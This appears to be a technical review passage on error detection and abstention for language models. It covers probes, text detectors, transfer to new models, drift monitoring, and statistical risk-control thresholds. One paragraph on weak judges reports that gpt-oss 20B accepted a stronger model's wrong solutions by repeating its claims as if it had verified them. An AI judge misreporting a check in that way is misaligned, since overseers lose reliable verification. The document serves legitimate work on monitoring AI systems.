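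IntroLM on Qwen3 8B was compared with DeBERTa, a small model that reads the prompt without access to Qwen3 8B's internals. "General questions" below combines MMLU, MMLU-Pro and grade-school math, and HotpotQA contains questions about several long passages.

| Questions | IntroLM AUROC | DeBERTa AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.891 | 0.758 |
| HotpotQA | 0.863 | 0.718 |
| Real chat prompts | 0.901 | 0.863 |

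This comparison is fairer than the one for Gnosis because both systems trained on the same questions and labels. But Qwen3 8B has about 18 times as many parameters as DeBERTa. DeBERTa also accepts at most 512 tokens, while the HotpotQA prompts average about 1,500. When the researchers limited IntroLM to the first 512 tokens, its AUROC on HotpotQA fell to 0.778, so more than half of its lead on that dataset came from text beyond DeBERTa's limit.

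Model size seems to explain most of the rest of IntroLM's advantage over DeBERTa. A preliminary test compared three ways of predicting whether Qwen3 1.7B would succeed. IntroLM had an AUROC of 0.842 when run on the 1.7B model itself and 0.838 when run on Qwen3 8B, while DeBERTa had 0.757. The 8B model thus had nearly the same advantage over DeBERTa without access to the 1.7B model's activations. Its knowledge may have made up for some missing private information, so a cleaner test would use models of equal size.

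### The same probe on different models

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran that test on hidden states computed from the question. They used Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of math problems. For each target model, they trained one probe on its own hidden states and others on the hidden states of outside models that read the same questions. All the probes learned from the same labels to predict whether the target model answered correctly.

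On the full question sets, the target model's own activations gave little or no advantage over an outside model's. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that an advantage existed but didn't show up because the models agreed so often. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so if an outside model's activations reflect its own success, they usually predict the target model's success too. They therefore also tested the probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

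The table shows the AUROC of the target model's own activations minus that of the best outside model, using the best layer for each. The outside models here also include Qwen3 32B.

| Target model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models disagree | MATH, all questions | MATH, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.031 | +0.081 | −0.004 | +0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | +0.030 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
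| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005 | +0.039 | +0.004 | +0.011 |

Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have private information about factual questions but not about math. The advantage on factual questions is absent in the early layers and grows from about layer 10 to 15 onward, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact from memory. Any model that reads a math problem seems able to detect its difficulty. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school math problems, the outside models did better when the two models disagreed, but each pair disagreed on only about 140 to 220 problems.

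The advantage on factual questions is real but small. The published differences imply that when models disagreed about these questions, the target model's own activations had an AUROC of roughly 0.53 to 0.59, and the best outside model's had 0.48 to 0.55. Both ranges are close to chance. The selection of questions also puts the outside model at a disadvantage. Only one of the two models is right on each question, so any sign in the outside model's activations that it will succeed is misleading about the target. An operator also can't identify these questions in use without already knowing which model is right. On the ordinary mix of questions, only Gemma's own activations gave an advantage.

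### Activations during the answer

Ashuach and colleagues' probes stop at the end of the question, so they can't detect anything that emerges as the model writes. Xiao and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this either, because it measures a yes-or-no verdict, which can leave out information that the activations contain. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows how much can be left out, using the half of the TruthfulQA items on which each model was most confident, 39% of which the models got wrong. Two kinds of probe ranked these items better than the model's own confidence did, with median AUROC gains of 0.18 and 0.30.

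Two models can therefore give equally good verdicts even if one has more useful activations. Xiao and colleagues trained their models to give the verdicts, which could have taught them to use some of the information in their activations, so their result is weak evidence against the activation claim.

A probe that beats a model's own verdict may still be no better than an outsider. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained probes on the activations of an observer, a separate model that reads the source passages, the question and the finished response. Across four observers, the probes detected unsupported responses with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same observers directly whether a response was unsupported gave 0.418 to 0.728. Some of that difference must come from training, since the probes learned from 15,090 labeled responses and the direct question used none.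 The test didn't include probes on the activations of the models that wrote the responses for comparison. It also suits an outsider unusually well, because the passages contain the evidence needed to check each response.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares how well a model's hidden states and its text predict correctness partway through a response, before the model has stated an answer. The hidden states did better than a classifier that counts words and letter sequences in the text. But when the researchers compared responses to the same question, the hidden states scored 0.655 and the classifier 0.611, a difference they couldn't distinguish from zero. The classifier is also a weak baseline because it has no factual knowledge.

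Probes may also pick up something other than correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examines cases where a model, when asked about an answer, rejected a correct one or endorsed a wrong one. After the early layers, probes trained on correctness labels often scored these wrong answers higher than the correct ones. Such a signal is specific to the model, but it fails on the confident errors that an operator most needs to catch.

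### A test that would settle it

Suppose two models, A and B, come from different families but have similar size and accuracy. Both answer the same questions. Each model then reads both sets of answers with the original prompts, which gives four sets of activations. The researchers train the same kind of detector on each set, using the same number of labeled answers. If $S_{B \to A}$ is the AUROC for predicting A's errors from B's activations, the average advantage of a model's own activations is

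$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(S_{A \to A} - S_{B \to A}) + (S_{B \to B} - S_{A \to B})\bigr].$$

If one model is a better reader overall, its advantage raises one difference and lowers the other, so it cancels out in their average, $G$. Suppose A's activations score 0.84 on A's own answers and 0.83 on B's, while B's score 0.86 on A's answers and 0.89 on its own. B is the better reader of both sets of answers, and $G$ is $(-0.02 + 0.06)/2 = 0.02$.

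The test should also include a text detector fine-tuned on the same labels, because a simple probe can miss information that a trained model would use. When Yang and colleagues studied predicting success on math problems before answering, a probe scored 0.70 to 0.71 on a measure that balances both kinds of decision, while models trained to make the prediction themselves scored 0.84 to 0.85. For reasoning models, researchers should run the test with and without the chain of thought, since customers often can't see it.

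None of the studies above runs this test on complete answers. The Gnosis experiment with related models comes closest, but it used one model family and gave the outsider no labels from the target model.

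## Does a detector still work on new questions and new models?

A detector learns from certain models' answers to certain questions. It may stop working if users start asking different questions, if the vendor updates the target model, or if the target model's knowledge grows far beyond the detector's.

*To Adapt or to Annotate* (2022), a paper on question answering, distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right output for each input does not, from label shift, in which the inputs stay the same but the outputs change. For a detector that reads only the question, updating the target model causes label shift, because the new version may correctly answer a question that the old one got wrong. A detector that also reads the answer is less affected, because whether an answer is correct, such as 408 for 17 × 24, doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

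### New questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, first stated the problem for question answering. Their target model was a version of BERT, a small language model, trained on the SQuAD dataset to find answers in Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from a dataset the model had not seen. The model correctly answered 81% of the questions from SQuAD, 40% to 48% from four of the five other datasets, and 18% from the fifth.

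The model's probabilities were lower on unfamiliar questions, but still too high. At a probability of 0.6, its answers were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. A single threshold therefore accepts too many answers to the unfamiliar questions. Mixing the two kinds of question also causes ranking errors, because an answer to an unfamiliar question can get a higher probability than a SQuAD answer that is more likely to be right. When all the questions came from one source, the probabilities worked about as well as a trained detector.

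Kamath and colleagues then trained a detector on the model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. In one version, half of the training examples came from an unfamiliar dataset other than the one used in the test.

| Score | Coverage at 20% risk | Coverage at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Detector trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
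| Detector trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training the detector on some unfamiliar questions, including ones the model got wrong, helped it with others, but how much depended on how similar the datasets were. Training on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use snippets from web pages, helped with the other. Training on other datasets didn't help much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

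Assessors, which use only the question, have done worse on new kinds of question. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, trained them on two collections of reasoning and knowledge questions, each time leaving out a whole category, such as arithmetic or legal questions, and testing on it. The AUROC generally fell, and for some categories it was poor even when the assessor had been trained on the target model's full results on all the others. Detailed text embeddings gave the best predictions on familiar questions but often did worse than simple averages of word vectors on unfamiliar ones. This suggests the assessors had learned features of the training questions rather than what makes questions difficult in general.

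The later PredictaBoard benchmark had a similar result. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors on MMLU-Pro exam questions and tested them on the 5,761 reasoning problems of BIG-Bench Hard. The assessors' predictions got worse, especially in calibration, and the best pairs of model and assessor changed, so an operator who chose a pair by its exam results could have chosen badly. Coverage at each error tolerance also fell, but part of that drop may be because GPT-4o, the most accurate model on the exam, had no results on BIG-Bench Hard.

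The eight-model detector of Xiao and colleagues, which reads the answer as well, kept almost all of its ranking ability. They trained it on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, with target-model figures that match those for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | AUROC | ECE | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the target's TriviaQA answers | 0.895 | 0.023 | 84.4% |
| Trained on eight models' MMLU answers | 0.896 | 0.105 | 82.8% |
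| The same, recalibrated on 5% of TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.031 | 84.4% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that their detector transfers less well to new datasets than to new models. The results in their table are more encouraging for rejection, because the detector's ranking matched that of one trained on the new questions and only its probabilities were miscalibrated. An operator who kept the old threshold would have missed the intended error rate, but about 700 labeled answers were enough to fix the calibration.

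The detector probably did well because it could check many of the facts itself. Even without training, the larger Qwen3 32B had an AUROC of 0.856 when asked for its confidence in the same model's TriviaQA answers. An assessor has no answer to check because it sees only the question. Xiao and colleagues did not test their question-only version on TriviaQA, so this explanation remains a guess.

Their test also used TriviaQA alone, while a deployed system would receive old and new questions together. If the detector scores answers to the new questions too high, a shared threshold will accept too many of them, as happened in Kamath and colleagues' experiment. Recalibration can fix this only if the operator can tell the two kinds of question apart and fit a separate curve to each.

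### Rejection by likelihood ratio

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to derive a score for use under covariate shift. Let $p_c(x)$ describe how often input $x$ occurs among the inputs a model gets right, and $p_w(x)$ how often it occurs among those it gets wrong. By the lemma, accepting an answer only when the likelihood ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ exceeds a threshold lets through the fewest wrong answers of any rule that withholds the same share of right answers.

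By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{correct})}.$$

The last fraction is the same for every input, so the ratio ranks inputs by the probability that the model answers them correctly, as Chow's rule does. If the mix of inputs changes but these probabilities do not, only the last fraction changes, so the ideal ranking stays the same. In practice, the ratio is hard to estimate for inputs unlike those in the record.

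One of Heng and Soh's scores does this with distances. It represents each input by a list of numbers from inside the classifier. For a new input, $u_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest past input that the classifier got right, and $v_i$ the distance to the $i$-th nearest that it got wrong. The score is

$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{v_i}{u_i}.$$

If the nearest successes are all at distance 2 and the nearest failures at distance 4, the score is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. For an input far from both, with distances of 10 and 11, the score is about 0.10. An ordinary distance score would reject the distant input just because it is unfamiliar. This is often too cautious, since BERT still answered at least 40% of the questions correctly in most of the unfamiliar datasets.

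On images, the ratio made a large difference. Heng and Soh tested the image classifier CLIP on seven sets of pictures, including sketches and digitally altered photographs. Using the ratio instead of ordinary distances lowered the average AURC from 0.098 to 0.059. The gap between the classifier's two highest outputs did slightly better on its own, at 0.057, and combining the two lowered the AURC to 0.050.

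The gain on text was small. For a classifier of Amazon reviews under shift, the ratio had an AURC of 0.142, slightly worse than the 0.139 from the classifier's highest probability, and the best combination reached 0.136. Heng and Soh leave generative language models to future work. An operator could compute the same distances from embeddings of past questions and answers, but these experiments don't show whether that would help.

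### New versions of the target model

Xiao and colleagues tested their detector on MMLU answers from Phi-3-mini and Qwen3 32B, neither of which was among the eight models in its training data.

| Score | Phi-3-mini: AUROC / ECE | Qwen3 32B: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's own P(True) | 0.643 / 0.042 | 0.861 / 0.073 |
| Detector trained on the target's answers | 0.853 / 0.026 | 0.876 / 0.022 |
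| Eight-model detector, new to the target | 0.876 / 0.017 | 0.877 / 0.029 |

Without any labeled answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3 32B, the detector ranked their answers at least as well as detectors trained on thousands of labeled answers from each. The Phi-3-mini result is more impressive because the training data included five Qwen models but none from Phi-3-mini's family. For Qwen3 32B, the detector cut the calibration error from 0.073 to 0.029 but raised the AUROC by only 0.016 over the model's own P(True), so it would improve rejection only a little. Both tests used the exam the detector was trained on, so they don't cover a new model and new questions at once.

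Xiao and colleagues also changed the settings of models the detector had been trained on. After they compressed Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, a fifth of the old labels no longer applied, yet the detector's AUROC was 0.890 on the original model and 0.897 on the compressed one. Lowering the temperature of Qwen2.5 7B also had almost no effect on the detector's performance.

Switching on reasoning in Qwen3 8B lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.872 to 0.827 when the detector could not see the reasoning. Many customers of commercial models can't see it either. The calibration error stayed near 0.02, so checking calibration alone would have missed the drop.

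Differences between generations of models can be larger. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method that searches for questions a model gets wrong, groups the failures of successive models by type. Some types disappear in newer models, and the failures that remain tend to involve specialized subjects. An assessor trained on an older model would keep rejecting questions that the newer one can answer.

### Profiling a new model with 100 questions

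The 2024 study by Pacchiardi and colleagues describes a way to update an assessor for a new model with little testing. The operator chooses about 100 reference questions that many older models have already answered. Each model's profile records which of these questions it got right and wrong. The assessor learns to predict success from a model's profile and features of the new question, such as its similarity to each reference question. To add a new model, the operator only has to run it on the 100 questions and grade the answers. If the model failed the reference questions most similar to a user's question, the assessor tends to give that question a low score.

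The researchers made the test fairly hard. On one collection, they trained on older OpenAI models and tested on four versions of GPT-4. On the other, they tested on versions of Claude and Llama and trained on no models from Anthropic or Meta. On familiar kinds of question, the profile method was only slightly worse than an assessor trained on the new model's results for thousands of questions. Using more than about 100 reference questions helped little, and choosing them at random worked as well as several more elaborate methods.

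A profile built from a hundred graded answers can help an assessor judge a new model, but it was much less dependable on unfamiliar kinds of question. For some categories, an assessor that ignored the profile and treated all models alike did better. When arithmetic was left out of the training data, one version using random reference questions had an AUROC below 0.4, so it tended to give higher scores to the questions the model would fail.

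### Carrying a white-box monitor to another model

Detectors that read text have an advantage when the target model changes, because every model's answers come in the same format, while internal signals have no common format. A model has many attention heads in each layer, each with its own attention map. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models had heads whose attention signaled a hallucination, but these heads were in different places, and the correlation across matching positions was 0.04.

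LEMON is a monitor designed to depend less on the positions of attention heads and layers. It treats tokens as points in a network and the attention between them as links. Reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change its results, and it avoids relying on a layer's exact number. It therefore looks for attention patterns anywhere in the model and combines them with token probabilities.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON to flag hallucinated tokens in summaries and other texts based on a source. They used six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, training on five and testing on the sixth, with each model held out in turn. LEMON's average AUROC was 0.694, compared with 0.598 for token probabilities and 0.514 for a probe on hidden states. The probe was unlikely to transfer because the researchers only padded the hidden states to equal length, and the same position in two models' hidden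 states may represent different things.

LEMON still outperformed token probabilities when both the model and the questions were new. On ten further pairings of model and dataset, which used open questions instead of source texts, its AUROC was 0.677, against 0.538 for token probabilities. LEMON can also stop a response partway through. When it did so in the original test, its average AURC was 0.089, compared with 0.123 for token probabilities.

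These figures aren't comparable with those for Xiao and colleagues' detector, which judges whole answers. LEMON doesn't require an operator to label a new model's answers, but it needs that model's attention maps, so it works only on models with open weights. On Llama 2 13B, it increased text generation time by 6% to 8%.

### Targets that know more than the detector

A detector can have far fewer parameters than its target and still answer knowledge questions about as accurately. Xiao and colleagues built theirs from Qwen3 8B, which answers 75.6% of MMLU questions correctly without reasoning. Gemma 3 27B, a target more than three times as large, gets 78.8%. The detector's success with Gemma is therefore little evidence of how well it would work on a target that is much more accurate on such questions.

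Suppose a detector would answer 60% of four-option questions correctly and rejects the target's answer whenever it would choose another option. Assume also that the two models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. The results per 100 questions would be:

| Target's accuracy | Answers rejected | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54 | 26 (48%) |
| 95% | 42 | 4 (10%) |

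About half of the answers the system rejects are wrong with the weaker target, but only about one in ten are wrong with the stronger one. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which would make the detector's disagreement even less useful. Training can teach a detector to give the target's answer more weight than its own knowledge, but it then has to rely on identifying the questions that are hard for the target.

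There appears to be no published test of a small trained detector on a 2026 frontier model, although one may exist. The closest evidence comes from language models that judge answers without being trained on the target model's errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) pairs recent models with somewhat weaker ones from the same family, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. It also reports that when gpt-oss 20B wrongly accepted gpt-oss 120B's solutions to programming problems, its reasoning nearly always took a shortcut, most often by repeating the stronger model's claims as if it had checked them. A trained detector gives a score without writing an argument, so it may not fail in the same way. But it could still learn to associate convincing explanations with correct answers, and stronger models can write convincing explanations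 for wrong ones.

### How to notice that a detector is out of date

An operator can track some warning signs without new labels: coverage at the current threshold, the distribution of scores, and how far new questions lie from those in the training record. A sudden change in any of these suggests that the questions or the model have changed. But stable figures do not prove that the detector still works. If it is as confident about unfamiliar questions as about familiar ones, coverage will stay the same while risk rises.

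To detect that, someone has to grade a random sample of the answers shown. Suppose the intended risk is 5%, and the operator grades 200 answers a week and sets an alarm for 17 or more errors. If the true risk stayed at 5%, chance would set off the alarm in about one week in 40. If it doubled to 10%, the alarm would go off about 80% of the time in the first week. With 50 graded answers and an alarm at six or more errors, the same doubling would set off the alarm less than 40% of the time, and false alarms would be more common. Separate counts for each department or type of question can reveal a failure that doesn't show in the overall average.

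The sample should also include withheld answers, which the operator can grade without showing them to users. Otherwise the operator won't notice if an improved target model now gets many of the rejected questions right. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), which studies when to back up a cheap verifier with a more reliable one, measures how far the scores of right and wrong answers overlap and how well the scores match actual accuracy. The operator can use the same two measurements to decide how to fix the detector. If right answers still score higher than wrong ones but the probabilities are off, a few hundred labels are probably enough to recalibrate it. If the scores overlap much more than before, the detector needs retraining on new answers.

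An operator can detect an unannounced change to the target model by running a fixed set of about 100 reference questions at regular intervals and comparing which ones the model answers correctly. Some results will change by chance when the model samples its answers, so the operator should first run the set twice on the same day to see how many changes are normal.

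## Can a rejection threshold guarantee a maximum error rate?

If an operator wants at most 5% of the shown answers to be wrong, the lowest threshold that met this limit on past answers may be too low, because a small sample can contain few errors by chance. For example, if 8% of the answers above a threshold are wrong in the long run, a sample of 20 still has a 19% chance of containing no errors. Risk-control procedures account for this chance variation, so an operator can promise with 95% confidence that at most 5% of shown answers will be wrong.

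### From labeled answers to a limit

The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold out some answers with correctness labels that played no part in building the score.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the held-out answers it accepts ($n$) and the errors among them ($k$).
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate among accepted answers.
4. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit.

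The bound is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still be reasonably likely. It is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the operator tolerates, here 0.05. The left side is the probability of $k$ or fewer errors among $n$ answers when the true error rate is $b$. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

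If the accepted answers contain no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = 0.05$, so

$$b = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The bound is 5.03% with 58 error-free answers and 4.95% with 59, so an operator needs at least 59 accepted answers to promise a 5% limit. A 1% limit requires at least 299 error-free answers. Each error raises the minimum, so a 5% limit requires 93 accepted answers if one is wrong and 124 if two are. The gap between the observed error rate and the limit can shrink as the number of labeled answers grows. With 500 accepted answers, a 5% limit allows up to 16 errors, an observed rate of 3.2%.

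Some methods use a simpler formula, Hoeffding's bound, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the observed error rate. It is valid but much looser, requiring 600 error-free answers instead of 59 for a 5% limit.

### Choosing among many thresholds

The 95% confidence applies to one threshold, chosen before the operator looks at the labels. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one passes by chance. If an operator ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, at least one would wrongly pass 64% of the time. In practice, tests of different thresholds share most of their answers, which lowers this figure, but it can still be well above 5%.

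The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) fixes a list of $K$ thresholds in advance and tests each with a failure chance of $\delta/K$. The chance that any of the $K$ bounds fails is then at most $\delta$. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the limit is unattainable. The paper's pseudocode omits the division and tests every observed score with the full $\delta$, so implementations should follow the formula in the text.

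Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, reduces the number of tests with a binary search. It sorts the $m$ held-out answers by score and first tests the threshold halfway down the list. If the bound is below the limit, the algorithm tries a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise it tries a higher one. The search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps, so with 1,000 answers the algorithm divides $\delta$ by 10.

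They tested the algorithm on image classifiers, requiring the error rate to stay within a set limit with 99.9% confidence. For a classifier that got 6.5% of small photographs wrong, coverage was 78.6% at a limit of 1%, and 0.92% of the accepted answers on new images were wrong. On ImageNet, coverage at a limit of 5% was 43% with one network and 49% with a more accurate one.

Binary search works best if risk always rises with coverage, but the ten-answer example at the start showed that it doesn't always. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues object in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) that the search may therefore fail to find a threshold that meets the limit. Even if it fails, the algorithm returns a valid bound for its final threshold, which the operator can check against the limit.

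*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a way to test several thresholds without dividing the allowed failure probability $\delta$ among them. The operator tests the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from the strictest down, and stops at the first one that fails. The scan can select a threshold whose true error rate is over the limit only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold in the order, and the chance of this is at most $\delta$.

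The table shows how many error-free answers each method needs at a threshold to certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence:

| Method | Failure chance allowed per test | Error-free answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, fixed in advance | 5% | 59 |
| Scan that stops at the first failure | 5% | 59 |
| Binary search over 1,000 answers | 0.5% | 104 |
| 20 thresholds, each tested separately | 0.25% | 117 |

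The strictest thresholds accept very few answers, and a threshold that accepts fewer than 59 can't pass even if all of them are right. The operator therefore has to start the scan at a threshold that accepts enough answers, or the scan will stop immediately.

### COIN

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models. It tests five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, and on TriviaQA. Each of 100 trials used half of the questions to set the threshold and the other half to test it. The average error rate stayed below every limit tested.

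With the error rate limited to 15%, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5 14B's correct answers on CommonsenseQA, while an earlier method, Conformal Alignment, kept 49%. At a limit of 19%, COIN kept all of them, but that limit probably required no rejection. The reported error rate levels off at 16.5% as the limit rises, which suggests that the model gets only 16.5% of the questions wrong when it answers all of them. A limit of 15% would then require little rejection.

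COIN set a stricter threshold when it had fewer labels. On TriviaQA, with a 15% limit on the error rate, the actual rate was 12.6% when half of the questions were used to set the threshold and 10.2% when only a tenth were. Both rates were within the limit, but an operator with fewer labels would have withheld more answers than necessary.

COIN often kept more correct answers on CommonsenseQA with Hoeffding's bound than with the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound, even though a looser bound can only lead to a stricter threshold. The likely reason is that Wang and colleagues scored a trial as zero if the error rate on its test questions exceeded the limit. A method that runs closer to the limit exceeds it by chance more often, so it gets more zeros.

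COIN's formula requires every stricter threshold to pass as well, as in the scan. However, its implementation instructions mention only the loosest threshold that passes, on the grounds that the error rate rises almost steadily as the threshold loosens. This shortcut can break a guarantee. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample for a related method from the same group. With a limit of 20%, that method picks the loosest threshold at which the errors plus one make up at most 20% of the accepted answers. For an artificial set of scores and 25 held-out answers, the true error rate was 20.8%.

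The repaired method starts from a threshold certified as safe using separate labels, then loosens it by a limited amount. It can reject more answers than the error limit requires. Qwen2.5 32B got only 16% of CommonsenseQA wrong, so it could have answered everything within a 20% limit, but the repaired method showed only 77.5% of its answers. Starting from the loosest certified threshold instead of the one with the largest safety margin raised this to almost 100%. Versions of Learn then Test had higher coverage than the repaired method in 51 of 60 comparisons, so this older scan seems the better default.

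### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid the problem of many thresholds by limiting the share of *all* questions that the system answers wrongly. Raising the threshold can only lower this share, because it never adds an answer. If the system would wrongly answer $k$ of $n$ held-out questions, conformal abstention chooses the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \leq \alpha,$$

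where $\alpha$ is the limit. The added 1 treats the next question as an error, which is the worst case. With 199 held-out questions and a 5% limit, the system may answer nine of them wrongly.

This is a weaker guarantee than a limit on risk. A system that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets five of them wrong meets a 5% limit, although a quarter of the answers users see are wrong. The basic version of the guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of held-out questions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested versions that hold with 95% confidence.

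The same rule doesn't apply to the error rate among shown answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the standard proof requires an error measure that only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. The paper's own guarantee becomes exact only as the number of labels grows, so it is of limited help to an operator with a few hundred labels.

### What the promise means

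Like any target risk, a 5% limit applies to the shown answers on average, not to each answer or group of answers. Suppose 90% of the shown answers concern routine matters and 2% of those are wrong, while the other 10% concern drug doses and 30% of those are wrong. The overall risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, which is within the limit. To give the same guarantee for answers about drug doses, the operator would need a separate threshold and at least 59 accepted, labeled answers about doses.

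The 95% refers to the random draw of the held-out sample. Up to one in 20 operators who follow the procedure will get a threshold whose true risk is above 5%, and they won't know it. Even when the true risk is within the limit, the error rate over a short run of answers can exceed it. If the true risk is exactly 5%, 100 shown answers have a 38% chance of containing six or more errors.

The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had Gemini Pro judge whether its own answers to scheduling puzzles matched the reference answers. After checking 100 judgments by hand, they estimated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. They had set error limits of 5% and 10%, so the true error rate under the 5% limit could be as high as 10%.

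### Why any score works

The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the score is. Dong and Shinnou's proof uses the score only to divide the answers into accepted and rejected ones. With any score and a fixed threshold, the accepted held-out answers are a random sample of the answers the system would show, so the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution.

A weak score reduces coverage instead. If the scores are random and the model gets 25% of questions wrong, the procedure will usually find no threshold that meets a 5% limit. Even a somewhat useful score can make the system abstain more often than a better one would. In the scheduling experiment, with a limit of 10% and 3,200 held-out questions, the system abstained on 22% of questions when it used the answer's log-probability and 11% when it counted how many of ten further responses matched the answer. Both scores kept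 the error rate within the limit.

An operator can therefore apply the procedure to a detector that reads only text, with the same guarantee as for a probe on the target model's activations. The held-out labels must be separate from those used to train the detector. A detector usually ranks its training answers better than new ones, so reusing the training answers would make the bound too low.

### When no threshold passes

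Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much a system must abstain even if its score is perfect. Suppose the model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and the limit is 10%. The best the system can do is withhold only wrong answers. If it withholds $x$ of them, it needs

$$\frac{40-x}{100-x} \leq 0.1,$$

which gives $x \geq 33.3$. For an error rate of $\mu$ and a limit of $\alpha$, the minimum abstention rate is $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$. More labels or a tighter bound can't lower this minimum, but a more accurate model can. An operator can calculate it from a few hundred labeled answers before building a detector.

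Kotte tested six open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets, which covered trivia, exam questions, extracting names from text and filling in structured records. The limits on the error rate ranged from 5% to 20%, with 90% confidence. Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold in 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. A bound that accounts for the variance of the errors certified a threshold in 72 combinations, and a test based on betting did so in 80.

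The betting test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each accepted answer being right. With an error limit of 10% and the largest bet allowed, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the wealth isn't expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 10 is then at most one in ten, so reaching 10 certifies the threshold with 90% confidence. This test did best when labels were scarce. With a tenth of the data for calibration, it certified 4.2% of the combinations, compared with 1.1% for Hoeffding's bound.

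Over five random splits of the data, the betting test certified 409 thresholds, and only one of them had an error rate above its limit on the test questions.

Kotte attributes the low success rate to the models' high error rates. These explain some cases, such as a set of search questions on which the models were wrong 80% of the time. To meet a 10% error limit, a system would have to withhold at least 78% of those answers. But on TriviaQA the minimum was only 38%, so a system with a perfect confidence score could have given up to 62% of its answers. The actual scores were far from perfect. Those based on token probabilities had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.62 on trivia and exam questions, and agreement among repeated answers had 0.60 to 0.82.

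The tests probably cause some of the failures too. Kotte's scan starts at the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 answers. With exactly 20 answers, none of the three tests can pass at a limit of 20% or lower, even if every answer is right, so the scan would stop at its first step. This matters less for scores that give many answers the top value. A tighter bound, Hoeffding–Bentkus, certified 479 thresholds over the five splits. Six of those exceeded their limits on the test questions, far fewer than the one in ten that the confidence level allows.

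### New questions and retrained models

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the held-out ones. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts the threshold after each outcome also failed in 14.

A third method stayed within the limit in all 16 cases by abstaining whenever it lacked enough evidence. It still answered 65% to 97% of the questions in streams where the limit was attainable. But it needs correctness labels for both withheld and shown answers. Kotte proved that no method that ever answers can guarantee the limit under arbitrary changes if it has labels only for shown answers. Grading a sample of withheld answers helps reveal when a detector is outdated, but it provides only part of the feedback this method requires.

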